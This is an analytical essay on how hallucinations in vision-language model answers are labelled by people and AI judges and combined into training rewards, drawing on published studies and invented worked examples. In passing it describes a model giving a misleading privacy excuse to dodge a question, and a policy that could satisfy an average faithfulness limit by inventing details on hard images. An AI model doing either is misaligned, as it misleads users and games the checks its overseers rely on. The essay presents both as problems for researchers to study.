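Y's description of the slipper as "a slipper it has chewed" is an inference, because the photograph shows only a chewed slipper next to a dog. Most raters would accept that the dog chewed it, and they would probably be right.

Sun and colleagues' airport example, with its "Welcome to Houston, Texas" sign, goes much further. One of their earlier models answered "an airport" and another "the Houston airport". Besides naming George Bush Intercontinental, LLaVA-RLHF placed the scene in the baggage claim area and added that the large sign indicates the airport's name and location. Its answer contains at least five claims:

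| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The place is an airport | the suitcases and the look of the hall |
| It is in Houston | the sign |
| This is the baggage claim area | a luggage carousel, or a sign for one |
| The airport is George Bush Intercontinental | its name in the picture, or knowing what the hall looks like |
| The sign gives the airport's name | reading the sign |

The sign fits either of Houston's two main airports. A rater could look up photographs of both and might find that the hall is in George Bush Intercontinental. The claim would then be true, but whether the image supports it depends on how much background knowledge the guidelines allow. SHEEP's guidelines accept "Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in view, but far more people recognise the Eiffel Tower than a baggage hall.

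A rater can check the claim about the sign without such research or any knowledge of Houston. If the quoted words are all that is on it, the sign names a city and a state but no airport. This error is arguably the worst in the answer because it presents a guess as something legible in the photograph. It is also easy to miss, since the answer sounds confident and raters in text experiments caught fewer errors in confident responses.

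The answer's extra detail does no harm to a user who only wants to know the city, but it could send someone picking up a passenger to the wrong airport.

### Eight minutes or seven seconds

Zhang and colleagues' raters needed more than eight minutes on average for a question with a long answer. Cui and colleagues' raters got through 500 samples an hour, or about seven seconds each, at a price of CNY 0.0568 per sample, which is less than one US cent. Both groups compared text with images, but they had very different jobs:

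| | Zhang and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | one image with four responses | one edited image with one answer, usually short |
| Judgement | three scores and a reason for each response, then a ranking with a reason | whether the image supports the answer |
| Doubtful cases | the rater still gives a score | the rater discards the sample |

Eight minutes for four responses is two minutes each, including the time to rank them. In that time, the rater has to read a response, check it, choose three scores and write down a reason. Checking the 30 claims in Y one at a time, at seven seconds each, would take three and a half minutes. Raters can work faster than that because they can confirm several claims in one look, such as a small black dog sitting on a wooden floor, but two minutes still leaves little time to search the shadows for a bowl.

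Cui and colleagues' raters also know where to look. If the question is how many elephants there are and the answer is "four", the rater counts elephants and ignores the rest of the picture. Counting questions make up 40% of the approved pairs and clock readings another 11%.

Cui and colleagues take a wrong answer that a model is likely to give and edit the image so that the answer becomes correct. Another model grades whether the edit worked, looks plausible and left the rest of the scene intact, and people see only the edits that score high enough. After a quick check, reviewers compare all the versions of an image that belong to one question. If a rater's work fails this comparison, someone else redoes it.

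Developers could break descriptions into single claims and pay for seven-second checks, but no number of these checks would reveal what a description leaves out. Thirty checks, enough for Y, would cost about CNY 1.70, or roughly 25 US cents. That price seems reasonable, since Sun and colleagues first reported paying 30 cents for a comparison of two whole responses. However, someone would first have to split Y into claims, and the hard ones, such as the missing bowl, would take longer than seven seconds to check.

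### Reference answers, captions and object lists

Developers can save raters some of this searching by giving them information about the image. Zhang and colleagues' guidelines refer to a "true answer" that the response should agree with. Raters for *Contextualized Evaluation* received several captions and a list of objects with their locations. Wang, Zekas and colleagues outlined each object on the image for people checking facts about a scene.

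Locations are the safest of these aids, because they direct the rater's attention without answering the question. Wang, Zekas and colleagues also had to direct their labelling model's attention, because it sometimes described a large object in the foreground when they wanted the clouds behind it. They solved this by blurring everything except the target and adding a close-up. The same two views would probably help a rater see small objects.

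Captions and reference answers are riskier because they are never complete. Suppose the reference for the living room is "A black dog on a wooden floor watches television near a red armchair." It mentions neither the slipper nor the bowl of water, so a rater who relies on it has the same reason to reject both, although only the slipper is real.

The rater can look at the photograph, but comparing the response with the true answer is quicker than searching the image, and guidelines can encourage this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues define an "accurate" response as one whose descriptions are correct and match the true answer. If a response mentions a slipper that is visible on the floor but missing from the true answer, the description is correct but has nothing to match. This happens more often as a response adds more true details, so the labels can end up penalising the detail that makes a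 description helpful.

Some references leave things out on purpose. Wang, Zekas and colleagues merge three or more overlapping objects of the same kind into a single item, because their lists were otherwise too hard to interpret. They also drop the relations between those objects. This suits their purpose, but the reference then can't support a true claim about who is standing next to whom in a crowd.

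References can also be wrong, especially when a model writes them. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 insert hallucinations into captions and label them, but about 30% of a random sample failed their standards. After GPT-4 cleaned up the data, a manual check found that over 97% met the standards.

A rater can safely use an incomplete reference by treating any detail it omits as unchecked instead of false. The rater uses the reference to confirm or reject the claims it covers, then checks the rest against the image. This saves less time than relying on the reference alone, because the remaining claims are often about small objects, which take the longest to find.

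### The dispute over MMHal-Bench

A judge that can't see the image can't check a response against it. When Sun and colleagues built their MMHal-Bench test, the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text, so they gave it the names of the object categories in the image and a careful answer written by a person. They tested this method on responses from LLaVA and IDEFICS, and GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 94% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination.

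Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark later in 2023 and concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because its text descriptions of the images were too incomplete. They kept GPT-4's scores for informativeness but had people judge hallucination.

Chance agreement doesn't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues' raters found hallucinations in 70.8% of LLaVA's responses on this benchmark. Two judges answering at random at that rate would agree 59% of the time. Correcting the observed 94% agreement for chance gives 0.85, which is still high.

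A more likely explanation is that the two teams graded different responses. Sun and colleagues wrote their questions so that a particular LLaVA model would get them wrong, and that model was one of the two in their agreement test. When the direct answer to a question is wrong, a grader can catch the error by comparing the response with the reference answer. But the reference answer may not help if the direct answer is right and the error is in an added detail. With the airport photo, GPT-4 could use the reference answer to confirm "Houston" but not to check "baggage claim area". Yu and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including GPT-4V, whose responses were more informative and so probably contained more details that the reference answers didn't cover.

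Results from 2026 also suggest that the method works less well on questions other than the original ones. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* compares grades from MMHal-Bench's method with the number of errors that raters marked, using 50 images for each of four models. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.33. Low correlations are not surprising, because a single grade from 0 to 6 can't closely match a count of errors, particularly in a long conversation. But they are a good reason not to assume that the 94% figure holds for long responses.

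### When the rater can't tell

Even with good aids, some claims remain doubtful, so the form needs to give raters a way to mark them. Sun and colleagues' form has a tie option but no "unsure" option, so a rater who found no difference and one who couldn't tell give the same label. Gunjal and colleagues offered an Unsure label but later merged it with Inaccurate to label whole sentences.

Cui and colleagues discard doubtful samples. They can do this because they had 137,097 successful edits to choose from, of which they kept about a third, and generating another image costs only CNY 0.35. Discarding also suits their purpose, since they want clean training examples and it doesn't matter much which ones they lose.

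Discarding every response that contains a claim the rater is unsure about works less well for long descriptions. If a rater is unsure about 3% of claims, independently of each other, this rule would keep 97% of answers that make one claim but only 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of descriptions that make 30. The remaining responses would be mostly short or vague.

Dropping only the doubtful claims avoids that but still distorts the results. If 5% of 900 easy claims and 40% of 100 hard ones are false, the true error rate is 8.5%. If raters discard all the hard claims, the measured rate is 5%, and the reward model gets no training on small, distant or half-hidden things, where the policy's error rate is highest.

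Keeping the doubtful claims and recording the reason for each doubt would be more useful. A specialist can settle a claim about a scan, and a developer can decide whether a dog on television counts as a dog. Nobody can confirm a name on a blurred badge, so "uncertain" is the correct label for that claim.

### When the response declines to answer

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such cases by generating 600 artificial images in which the detail the user asks for is missing or illegible, such as a clock without hands or a badge with blurred text. Human raters labelled a response as non-hallucinated if it refused, admitted that the detail was missing or expressed appropriate uncertainty. They labelled it as a hallucination if it gave a specific name, number or object.

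The rule is right for these images because no specific answer could be correct. It also encourages models to recognize when a question can't be answered, which they do badly. *Contextualized Evaluation* includes questions with a false premise, such as what a man is using to eat a cake when there is no man, and these had the highest hallucination rate of its four question types. Zhang and colleagues show a geometry problem that gives too little information to work out a length. Two models tried anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked one of the wrong attempts first. The human rater noted that the problem lacked the necessary conditions.

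The rule counts any refusal as non-hallucinated, whatever reason the model gives. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the model is told to give the name on an unreadable badge and not to refuse. It replies that the name is "not to be disclosed" because of privacy and security. This reply counts as non-hallucinated, just as an admission that the text is illegible would, even though it implies that the name is readable. A rater who also judged the explanation would mark it as misleading.

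Hedged guesses are also hard to judge. Asked for the time on an illegible watch, a model replies that glare distorts the display but that it seems to read approximately 3:13. The rule allows a response to express uncertainty but not to give a specific time, and this one does both. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the severity of each response on a five-level scale, where a plain refusal is at level 1 and a hedged or partial guess is at level 3, which counts as "emerging hallucination". The scale is the better guide here, because a user who reads "approximately 3:13" will probably think it is about quarter past three.

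In an ordinary photograph, the rater doesn't know in advance that the detail is missing and has to establish that first:

| | The response gives the detail | The response declines |
|---|---|---|
| The detail is visible | the rater checks it | evasive |
| The detail is missing or illegible | hallucination | correct |

Z belongs in the top row. Hong and colleagues' images all belong in the bottom row, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. That is acceptable in a test of whether models invent details, but a policy trained on the same labels would learn to refuse. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in MMHal-Bench, where short or evasive answers can score well, and they recommend using it alongside a more general test of response quality.

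Training data could cover both rows by pairing images. Cui and colleagues already edit a photograph so that the same question has a different right answer, and a developer could use this technique to make a readable and a blurred version of a badge. "I can't read the name" would be correct for the blurred badge and evasive for the readable one, so a reward model could not label both correctly without using the image.

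## Can models do the rating?

Developers began to use models as judges soon after models could take images as input, mainly because human raters are expensive. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V score responses to 82,400 prompts for about 0.4 US cents per prompt. Sun and colleagues had paid about 50 cents per human comparison.

At least four models from a pool of twelve answered each prompt. GPT-4V received the image, the prompt and four responses in a single query. It gave each response separate scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, with reasons.

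Li, Xie and colleagues doubted that GPT-4V had judged helpfulness and faithfulness independently. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution, and they suspected that a response's apparent helpfulness had influenced its faithfulness score. Similar distributions can't prove this, because the high helpfulness scores and the high faithfulness scores could belong to different responses. The average scores for the twelve models are better evidence, because helpfulness and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.98 across them.

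Some of that correlation must be real, since a weak model tends to be both less accurate and less useful. GPT-4V also didn't just give the same score twice. Only two of the twelve models scored lower on faithfulness than on helpfulness, and both were versions of LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues had trained to hallucinate less. The gaps were under a tenth of a point, but in the opposite direction from what the training was meant to achieve.

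To test GPT-4V against people, the researchers asked volunteers to compare 200 pairs of responses using the same guidelines. GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. But the volunteers compared overall quality, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4V can judge faithfulness separately. It could match people's overall choices and still let a response's helpfulness affect its faithfulness rating, or the reverse.

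Li, Xie and colleagues also trained the same model on 1,400 of GPT-4V's preference pairs and, separately, on the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on two tests of broader ability. GPT-4V's preferences improved perception and left hallucination about the same. The results differ partly because the datasets cover different things, as RLHF-V's raters corrected only hallucinations.

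### Checking one claim at a time

A judge that scores a whole response has to find the errors, decide how serious they are and ignore the writing style, all at once. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, gave the judge a much smaller task. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. Another model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, and a multimodal model answers it while looking at the image.
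3. The score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes".

Take the sentence from Y about the people and the objects on the floor. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Question | Yes | No | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there two people in the room? | 0.10 | 0.90 | rejected |
| Is there a sofa behind the dog? | 0.15 | 0.85 | rejected |
| Are the people watching from the sofa? | 0.05 | 0.95 | rejected |
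| Are there two remote controls on the floor? | 0.20 | 0.80 | rejected |
| Is there a bowl of water on the floor? | 0.60 | 0.40 | accepted |

The sentence scores −4 when it should score −5. The judge accepted the bowl, perhaps because a bowl of water often stands near a dog. If the judge also rejects the claim about dogs' eyesight, Y gets −5 in total. X gets −1 for its cushion and Z gets 0, so the order is Z, X, Y, the same as when raters answered Sun and colleagues' Question 1.

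Splitting the response removes one source of the halo effect, because the judge answers a question about a sofa without seeing whether the rest of the response is confident, pleasant to read or useful. But the score covers only faithfulness and, like other checks of single claims, misses omissions such as the slipper missing from X.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the same model with the same settings, so they would differ little in style. They also dropped pairs in which the preferred response was much shorter, until the average difference in length was under one word. That makes a policy unlikely to learn to prefer replies as short as Z, but a vague description could still beat a specific one of the same length.

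The supplement to *RLAIF-V* compares scoring a response by its number of rejected claims with scoring it by the percentage of its claims that were rejected. People agreed with 96.7% of the preferences based on the number and 83.3% of those based on the percentage. A percentage seems fairer to long responses, but adding true, trivial claims lowers it. A response with five false claims out of 30 would beat one with a single false claim out of five.

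When the same judge instead gave each response one overall score, agreement fell to 66.7%. The drop may be partly because the overall score covered helpfulness as well as trustworthiness. The sample may also have been small, since 96.7%, 83.3% and 66.7% match 29, 25 and 20 pairs out of 30. Even so, a difference of nine pairs in 30 is hard to attribute to chance.

By the same measure, people agreed with 92.3% of VLFeedback's preferences. That is much higher than 76%, partly because this measure counts a preference as correct if people consider the two responses equally good.

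Jing and Du (2024) also split responses in *FGAIF*, but they separated the kinds of error. ChatGPT divided each response into parts and sorted them by whether they concerned an object's existence, an attribute or a relation. LLaVA 1.5 then checked the parts. In Y's sentence, the sofa would be an existence error and its position behind the dog a relation error. Jing and Du used the results to train fine-grained reward models, which then guided reinforcement learning. A developer can learn more about what went wrong from this than from a single count, but all three kinds of error concern faithfulness, so helpfulness still has to be rated separately.

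### The case for people

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues argued that models could not yet replace people for this work, because they missed small differences between responses. They tested GPT-4o on 170 pairs from MM-RLHF, using their raters' rankings as the correct answers:

| Type of question | GPT-4o chose the response that raters preferred |
|---|---|
| Long answer | 95% |
| Video | 80% |
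| Safety | 72% |
| Multiple choice | 69% |
| Short answer | 56% |
| All | 74% |

These results only partly support the argument. Zhang and colleagues singled out long responses with a few minor errors as especially hard for models to rank, yet GPT-4o did best on long answers. It did little better than guessing on short ones, where a single misread number can decide which response is right. A gap of 39 points is convincing even with only about 35 pairs of each type.

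The overall figure, 74%, is also close to the 76% that Li, Xie and colleagues took as evidence that GPT-4V was a reliable substitute for people. The two teams drew opposite conclusions because Li, Xie and colleagues compared how often GPT-4V agreed with people to how often people agreed with each other, while Zhang and colleagues treated their raters' ranking as the truth and counted any disagreement as GPT-4o's mistake. If a second group of raters had matched the first only 76% of the time, GPT-4o would have been nearly as good as another person. MM-RLHF's raters had more time and closer supervision than most, so they may well have agreed more often than that, but the table has no human score for comparison.

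The stronger examples involve flawed questions. One was whether mint or dark grey is darker, with only "no" and "yes" as answer options. GPT-4o ranked a response that chose "yes" first and called it accurate. The human rater rejected every response and wrote that the options did not fit the question. Another question was about the latitude of a township that meets two conditions in a table. No township meets both, but GPT-4o preferred a response that gave a latitude.

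Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. The comparison was also slightly unfair to GPT-4o, which had to rank the responses it was given, while human raters could write a better answer. A judge that could reply "none of these" might have caught some of the flaws.

All of these results concern models from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Zou and colleagues tested newer but small models, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on seven sets of preference pairs. Without further training, the models chose the preferred response in 56%, 69% and 68% of pairs. Scalar reward models of the same sizes, trained on preference pairs, reached 70%, 80% and 78%. Many of those preferences depend on safety or general usefulness, so the figures don't show how well the models find visual errors. The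 strongest models of late 2026 are also far larger. A useful new comparison would give those models and careful raters the same responses, then have experts settle every disputed claim by checking the image.

### Two instructions for a judge

A judge's instructions also affect what it measures, and two sets from 2026 take nearly opposite approaches. In *AnE*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge to measure how much hallucinated reasoning two sources of training data contained. They gave it the image, the question and the answer, and asked for one hallucination score from 0 to 5, where 5 is worst. The judge also named the type of error and explained it in a sentence. Answers that scored 4 or 5 counted as hallucinated.

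Zou and colleagues wanted a judge that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Besides warning the judge against mere visual fact-checking, they instruct it not to favour a response for being shorter or more cautious, and not to reward invented objects. The judge writes a short critique and must then choose A or B, with no ties.

The two judges would probably treat the living-room responses like this:

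| Response | Hallucination score | Preference judge |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, for a minor unsupported claim | beats Z and probably Y |
| Y | 4, for major invented content | probably loses to X, and could win or lose against Z |
| Z | 0, or at least 3 if the judge considers it off task | loses to X |

Z is hard to score for hallucination. It contains nothing false, so it could get a 0. But the instructions also count "task deviation", and Z barely attempts the detailed description the user asked for, so a judge could give it a 3, which is worse than X's score. The score would then partly reflect helpfulness as well as faithfulness, even though the instructions don't mention helpfulness. This does little harm when a developer is looking for bad training examples, since an off-task answer is also a bad example, but it would be a problem in a reward meant to separate the two qualities.

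The hard case for the preference judge is comparing Y with Z, because the rule against invented objects counts against Y and the rule against favouring caution counts against Z. Whichever the judge picks, its choice mixes faithfulness and helpfulness, as a rater's overall choice does. The critique may give the reason, but Zou and colleagues reward the judge for matching the human label and don't score the critique separately.

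The preference instructions work better for questions that can't be fully answered from the image. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the user asks what period some men's costumes suggest. One response names the American Revolutionary War era. The other gives a range from the mid-1700s to the early 1800s and adds that the photo can't establish an exact date. People preferred the second. A judge looking only for unsupported claims might object to both, even though the user asked for a cautious estimate.

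A developer who wants separate labels could use both judges, after removing task deviation from the hallucination score. The first would measure faithfulness and the second overall preference. Neither measures helpfulness separately, so a helpfulness label would need a third set of instructions.

### When a model judges its own responses

A model that judges its own responses may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to associate dogs with bowls of water, and describes a bowl that isn't in the image. When it judges that description, the same association may lead it to mark the bowl as present. A different model trained on similar data could have the same association, so switching judges doesn't fully solve the problem.

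Shared mistakes also make progress look better than it is. Imagine that a policy's responses contain 100 false claims, and that the judge catches 80 of them. Training then removes 70 of the 80 but none of the 20 that the judge misses:

| | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the judge finds | 80 | 10 | 88% |
| False claims the judge misses | 20 | 20 | none |
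| All false claims | 100 | 30 | 70% |

The improvement is real, but the judge's scores exaggerate it, and the judge can't detect two-thirds of the remaining errors. More training with the same judge won't remove those errors, and the result has to be measured by other means.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues had OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, label its own responses claim by claim, then trained it on the labels. In a human evaluation on the same 146 prompts as RLHF-V, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, a relative reduction of 32%. LLaVA 1.5, with a much larger model as its judge, improved by 34% on the same test. The starting models were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but OmniLMM's labels were clearly accurate enough to reduce its own hallucinations.

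This is possible because answering "Is there a sofa behind the dog?" is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake. While writing, a model can start naming what living rooms usually contain instead of what is in the image, whereas a direct question makes it check the image. The method fails when the model would also get the direct question wrong.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, gave the judge a further advantage over the writer. They had a model describe both clear images and versions corrupted with noise, sometimes with a prompt that encouraged speculation. The same model then judged each phrase against the clear image. They trained a small reward model on these judgments and used it to steer later responses during generation, without changing the original model.

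For LLaVA 1.5, this halved the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image, from 7.8% to 3.9% on the AMBER benchmark. The share of real objects that the descriptions covered fell slightly, from 51.0% to 48.2%. A clear view can expose mistakes caused by noise or a leading prompt, but it is less likely to expose mistakes the model also makes when the view is clear.

Zhang and colleagues, the MM-RLHF team, were more pessimistic about small models improving themselves. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of a model's attempts were wrong, and sometimes identical, so a judge would have no correct answer to choose.

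Asking a model to check its own judgement may not help either. In one of Zou and colleagues' experiments, a single model judged a pair, criticised that judgement, and then revised it. Late in training, its first judgements were correct for 66.0% of pairs and its revised ones for 62.9%. These figures come from training data and concern preference, but they are a reason not to treat self-criticism as an independent check.

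### Sharing the work

People and models can each do the part they are better at. In MM-RLHF, raters wrote brief reasons and GPT-4o expanded them. Reward models trained without written reasons chose the preferred response in 75% of the 170 test pairs. Adding the raters' brief reasons raised this to 79%, and using the expanded versions raised it to 85%.

GPT-4o was instructed to add nothing speculative, but in the published example it added details that weren't in the rater's note. For the map of poverty rates, the rater wrote only that the answer was correct and the description was not. GPT-4o identified the shading ranges as the error and described how California is shaded. That is the right error, but the rater never confirmed those details, and the reward model is trained on them as if a person had confirmed them.

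In the reverse arrangement, a model writes first and people correct it. For a benchmark of 120 images, Yu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V describe each image in response to six different prompts, and GPT-4 merged the results. People then added missing details and fixed mistakes over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified each description. The final versions averaged 706 words. GPT-4 used them to compare responses without seeing the image, and people agreed with 96 out of 100 verdicts, compared with 85 out of 100 for MMHal-Bench. The team chose this method because they had found that GPT-4V, when shown the images directly, was often wrong about which objects were present and how many there were. This much work per image is practical for a benchmark but would hardly be practical for 80,000 training prompts.

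For training data, a model could flag suspicious claims and people could check them. The judge in the example above rejects five of Y's 30 or so claims, and at Cui and colleagues' pace of seven seconds per check, a person could review them in 35 seconds. This review would catch true claims that the judge had wrongly rejected, but it would miss the bowl of water, which the judge had wrongly accepted.

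To find such errors, raters could also check a random sample of the accepted claims. Five more checks would bring the total to 70 seconds but would have only a one-in-five chance of including the claim about the bowl, so they would miss most of the judge's errors in any single response. Over thousands of responses, though, the sample would show how often the judge accepts false claims and which kinds it accepts most. Raters should see the flagged and sampled claims mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so that they look for the bowl in the image rather than defer to the judge.

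## How do separate judgements become one reward?

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both need one number for each response, whether people or models supply the labels. A developer with separate labels for faithfulness and helpfulness must therefore decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose two reward models have scored the three living-room descriptions from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented:

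| Response | Faithfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Z | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

If faithfulness and helpfulness have equal weight, Y wins, even though it describes people who aren't in the image. If faithfulness has strict priority and helpfulness only breaks ties, Z wins, though it says little more than that there is an animal indoors. If the developer rejects every response that scores below 0.8 for faithfulness and then takes the most helpful one left, X wins. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the combining rule matters as much as the labels.

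Changing the weights can also produce any of the three results. If faithfulness has weight w and helpfulness has 1 − w, Y wins when w is below 0.56, X wins between 0.56 and 0.78, and Z wins above that. But a weighted sum can't select some compromises. If X scored only 0.2 for helpfulness, it would still win with the floor of 0.8, but it wouldn't win at any value of w, because either Y or Z would always have a higher total.

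### Priority built into the labels

Sun and colleagues had raters combine the judgements, instructing them to put hallucination first, and trained one reward model on the resulting preferences with the usual pairwise loss. This method has no weights to choose, but a developer who found the resulting policy too cautious would need new labels because there would be no weight to adjust. Sun and colleagues could combine the separate honesty model they were considering with a rule that puts its score first, as the Llama 2 team did for safety.

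They did adjust the reward in other ways. In early experiments, the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations, so they gave it extra information about the image, such as five captions written by people. They also penalised wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer was known. They added another penalty that grew with the length of the response, because trained models tended to write more and hallucinate more as a result. This penalty doesn't depend on accuracy, so a true mention of the slipper lowers the reward as much as an equally long mention of the invented bowl.

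### Adding up separate rewards

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined three reward models with fixed weights. In its text-only task, the policy answered questions using passages supplied with them.

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − drift penalty

The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and the factuality model does the same for each full sentence. The policy receives each reward at the end of the part or sentence being scored, which helps it learn where it went wrong. Completeness is a single score for the whole answer.

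How much each quality counts depends on more than its weight. In an answer with five sentences and ten parts, factuality contributes at most 2.5 points and relevance at most 3, although relevance has the smaller weight. True sentences can also make up for false ones. Y has three correct sentences and two with errors, so it would earn 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 for factuality. X has one correct sentence and one with an error, so it would earn 0.

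Wu and colleagues tested what happens when only the weight on relevance changes. In the table, relevance is the share of sentence parts without an error, and factuality is the share of sentences without one:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

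Putting more weight on relevance made answers shorter and less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy stays accurate by drawing on the passages, and that the relevance reward discourages this. A photograph has no text to copy, and longer image descriptions tend to contain more errors. More weight on relevance might therefore make image descriptions more faithful, so developers can't just reuse the weights from text tasks.

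They also removed one reward model at a time. Without the factuality model, the policy answered briefly and hallucinated a lot, and the share of correct sentences fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Without the relevance model, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179 as the policy copied from the passages. Without the completeness model, answers were concise and factual but left things out.

All these scores come from the reward models used in training, which make mistakes. The factuality model, for instance, judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. Human raters also compared this policy with one trained on overall preferences, using 200 questions. They preferred this policy on 30.5% of questions and the other on 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. That difference of 12 questions could be chance, although the raters also found fewer factual errors in this policy's answers.

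### A threshold

The rule in *Llama 2* switches between two reward models:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On an ordinary prompt, a response that is safe enough gets no extra reward for being safer. The same rule for faithfulness would not reward the policy for retreating from X to Z once X was faithful enough. The Llama 2 team then rescaled the scores to balance them against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

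A threshold's usefulness depends on how accurately the model scores responses. On the team's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it. On untagged prompts, the other 45% of unsafe responses would be scored on helpfulness alone. If a faithfulness model missed a similar share of hallucinations, an invented detail that made a description richer would often raise the reward.

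Raising the threshold to 0.8 without changing the rest of the rule would also backfire. Y would fail and receive its faithfulness score of 0.5, while X would pass and receive its helpfulness score of 0.4, so Y would win. This matters less with a threshold of 0.15, because a failing response can't score above 0.15. A high threshold needs an extra step that puts every failing response below every passing one, such as subtracting 1 from the failing scores.

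A floor also requires scores with a fixed meaning, but pairwise training determines only the differences between scores. The Llama 2 team found that its reward model's scores still matched raters' grades on a seven-point scale well. A developer shouldn't assume the same will happen with another model, and can ask raters for absolute judgements directly.

### A limit on average cost

Dai and colleagues did so for Safe RLHF, which is text-only. Besides comparing responses, their raters labelled each one harmful or harmless. The researchers used both kinds of label to train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair of responses, the loss is

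−log σ( C(more harmful) − C(less harmful) ) − log σ( s₁C₁ ) − log σ( s₂C₂ )

where C₁ and C₂ are the two costs, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 2 and a harmless one has a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the harmless response now has a cost of 9 and the total jumps to 9.05. The extra labels thus fix zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful.

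With that boundary in place, the training goal is to

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where the developer chooses d, and a larger d demands a lower average cost. Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to stay at or below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average.

To enforce the limit, which the developer sets, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as an adjustable weight on cost. Training alternates between updating the policy to maximise helpfulness − λ × cost and updating λ, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

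A minimum on average faithfulness still allows some responses that fall below it, as the living-room scores show. Suppose a policy can write only X, Y or Z, and its average faithfulness must be at least 0.8. The most helpful policy writes X three-quarters of the time and Y the rest. Its average faithfulness is exactly 0.8, and its average helpfulness is 0.525, compared with 0.4 for always writing X. The same minimum applied to each response would never allow Y. Over many images, a policy could meet the minimum average by describing easy photographs accurately and inventing details in hard ones.

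Dai and colleagues compared their method, Safe RLHF, with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's judgements. In theory, some fixed weight usually leads to the same best policy as a limit on the average cost. Safe RLHF's advantage probably comes from finding that weight and adjusting it during training, and a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

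Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the model as more helpful. The later rounds added new prompts and labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone. Using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less, which suggests that the comparisons are useful in addition to the yes-or-no labels.

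None of the image projects described so far trains its policy this way. To try it, a developer would need raters to say whether each response contains a hallucination, as well as which of two responses is worse. Sun and colleagues asked raters only for the comparison.

### Writing the reasons before the score

For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues collected separate scores for faithfulness and helpfulness, but trained their reward model on the overall rankings and written reasons instead. Raters therefore still decide how much weight each quality gets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the separate scores remain underused.

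The reward model first writes a critique of a response and then scores the response in light of it. It learns both tasks together:

critique loss = −sum of log p(each word of the reference critique, given the image, prompt, response and earlier words)

scoring loss = −log σ( r(chosen, its critique) − r(rejected, its critique) )

total loss = critique loss + scoring loss

The critique loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the reference critique, which is GPT-4o's expansion of a rater's note. During training, the scoring part is given this reference critique so that poor early critiques don't disrupt its learning. After training, it has to use the critique the model has just written.

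Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of the reasons with a stricter measure than accuracy on individual pairs. It counts a prompt as correct only if the model orders every pair of responses to it correctly:

| Version | Prompts with every pair correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on preference pairs only | 50% |
| With raters' brief reasons | 57% |
| With expanded reasons | 67% |
| With human critiques supplied at test time | 87% |

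Zhang and colleagues describe the gain from brief reasons as 5%, although their table shows seven points. Either figure is weak evidence, because the percentages fit a test of 46 prompts, where seven points is three prompts. The paper's breakdown by question type gives the version without reasons 26 correct prompts instead of 23. The version with brief reasons also has 26, so the breakdown shows no gain.

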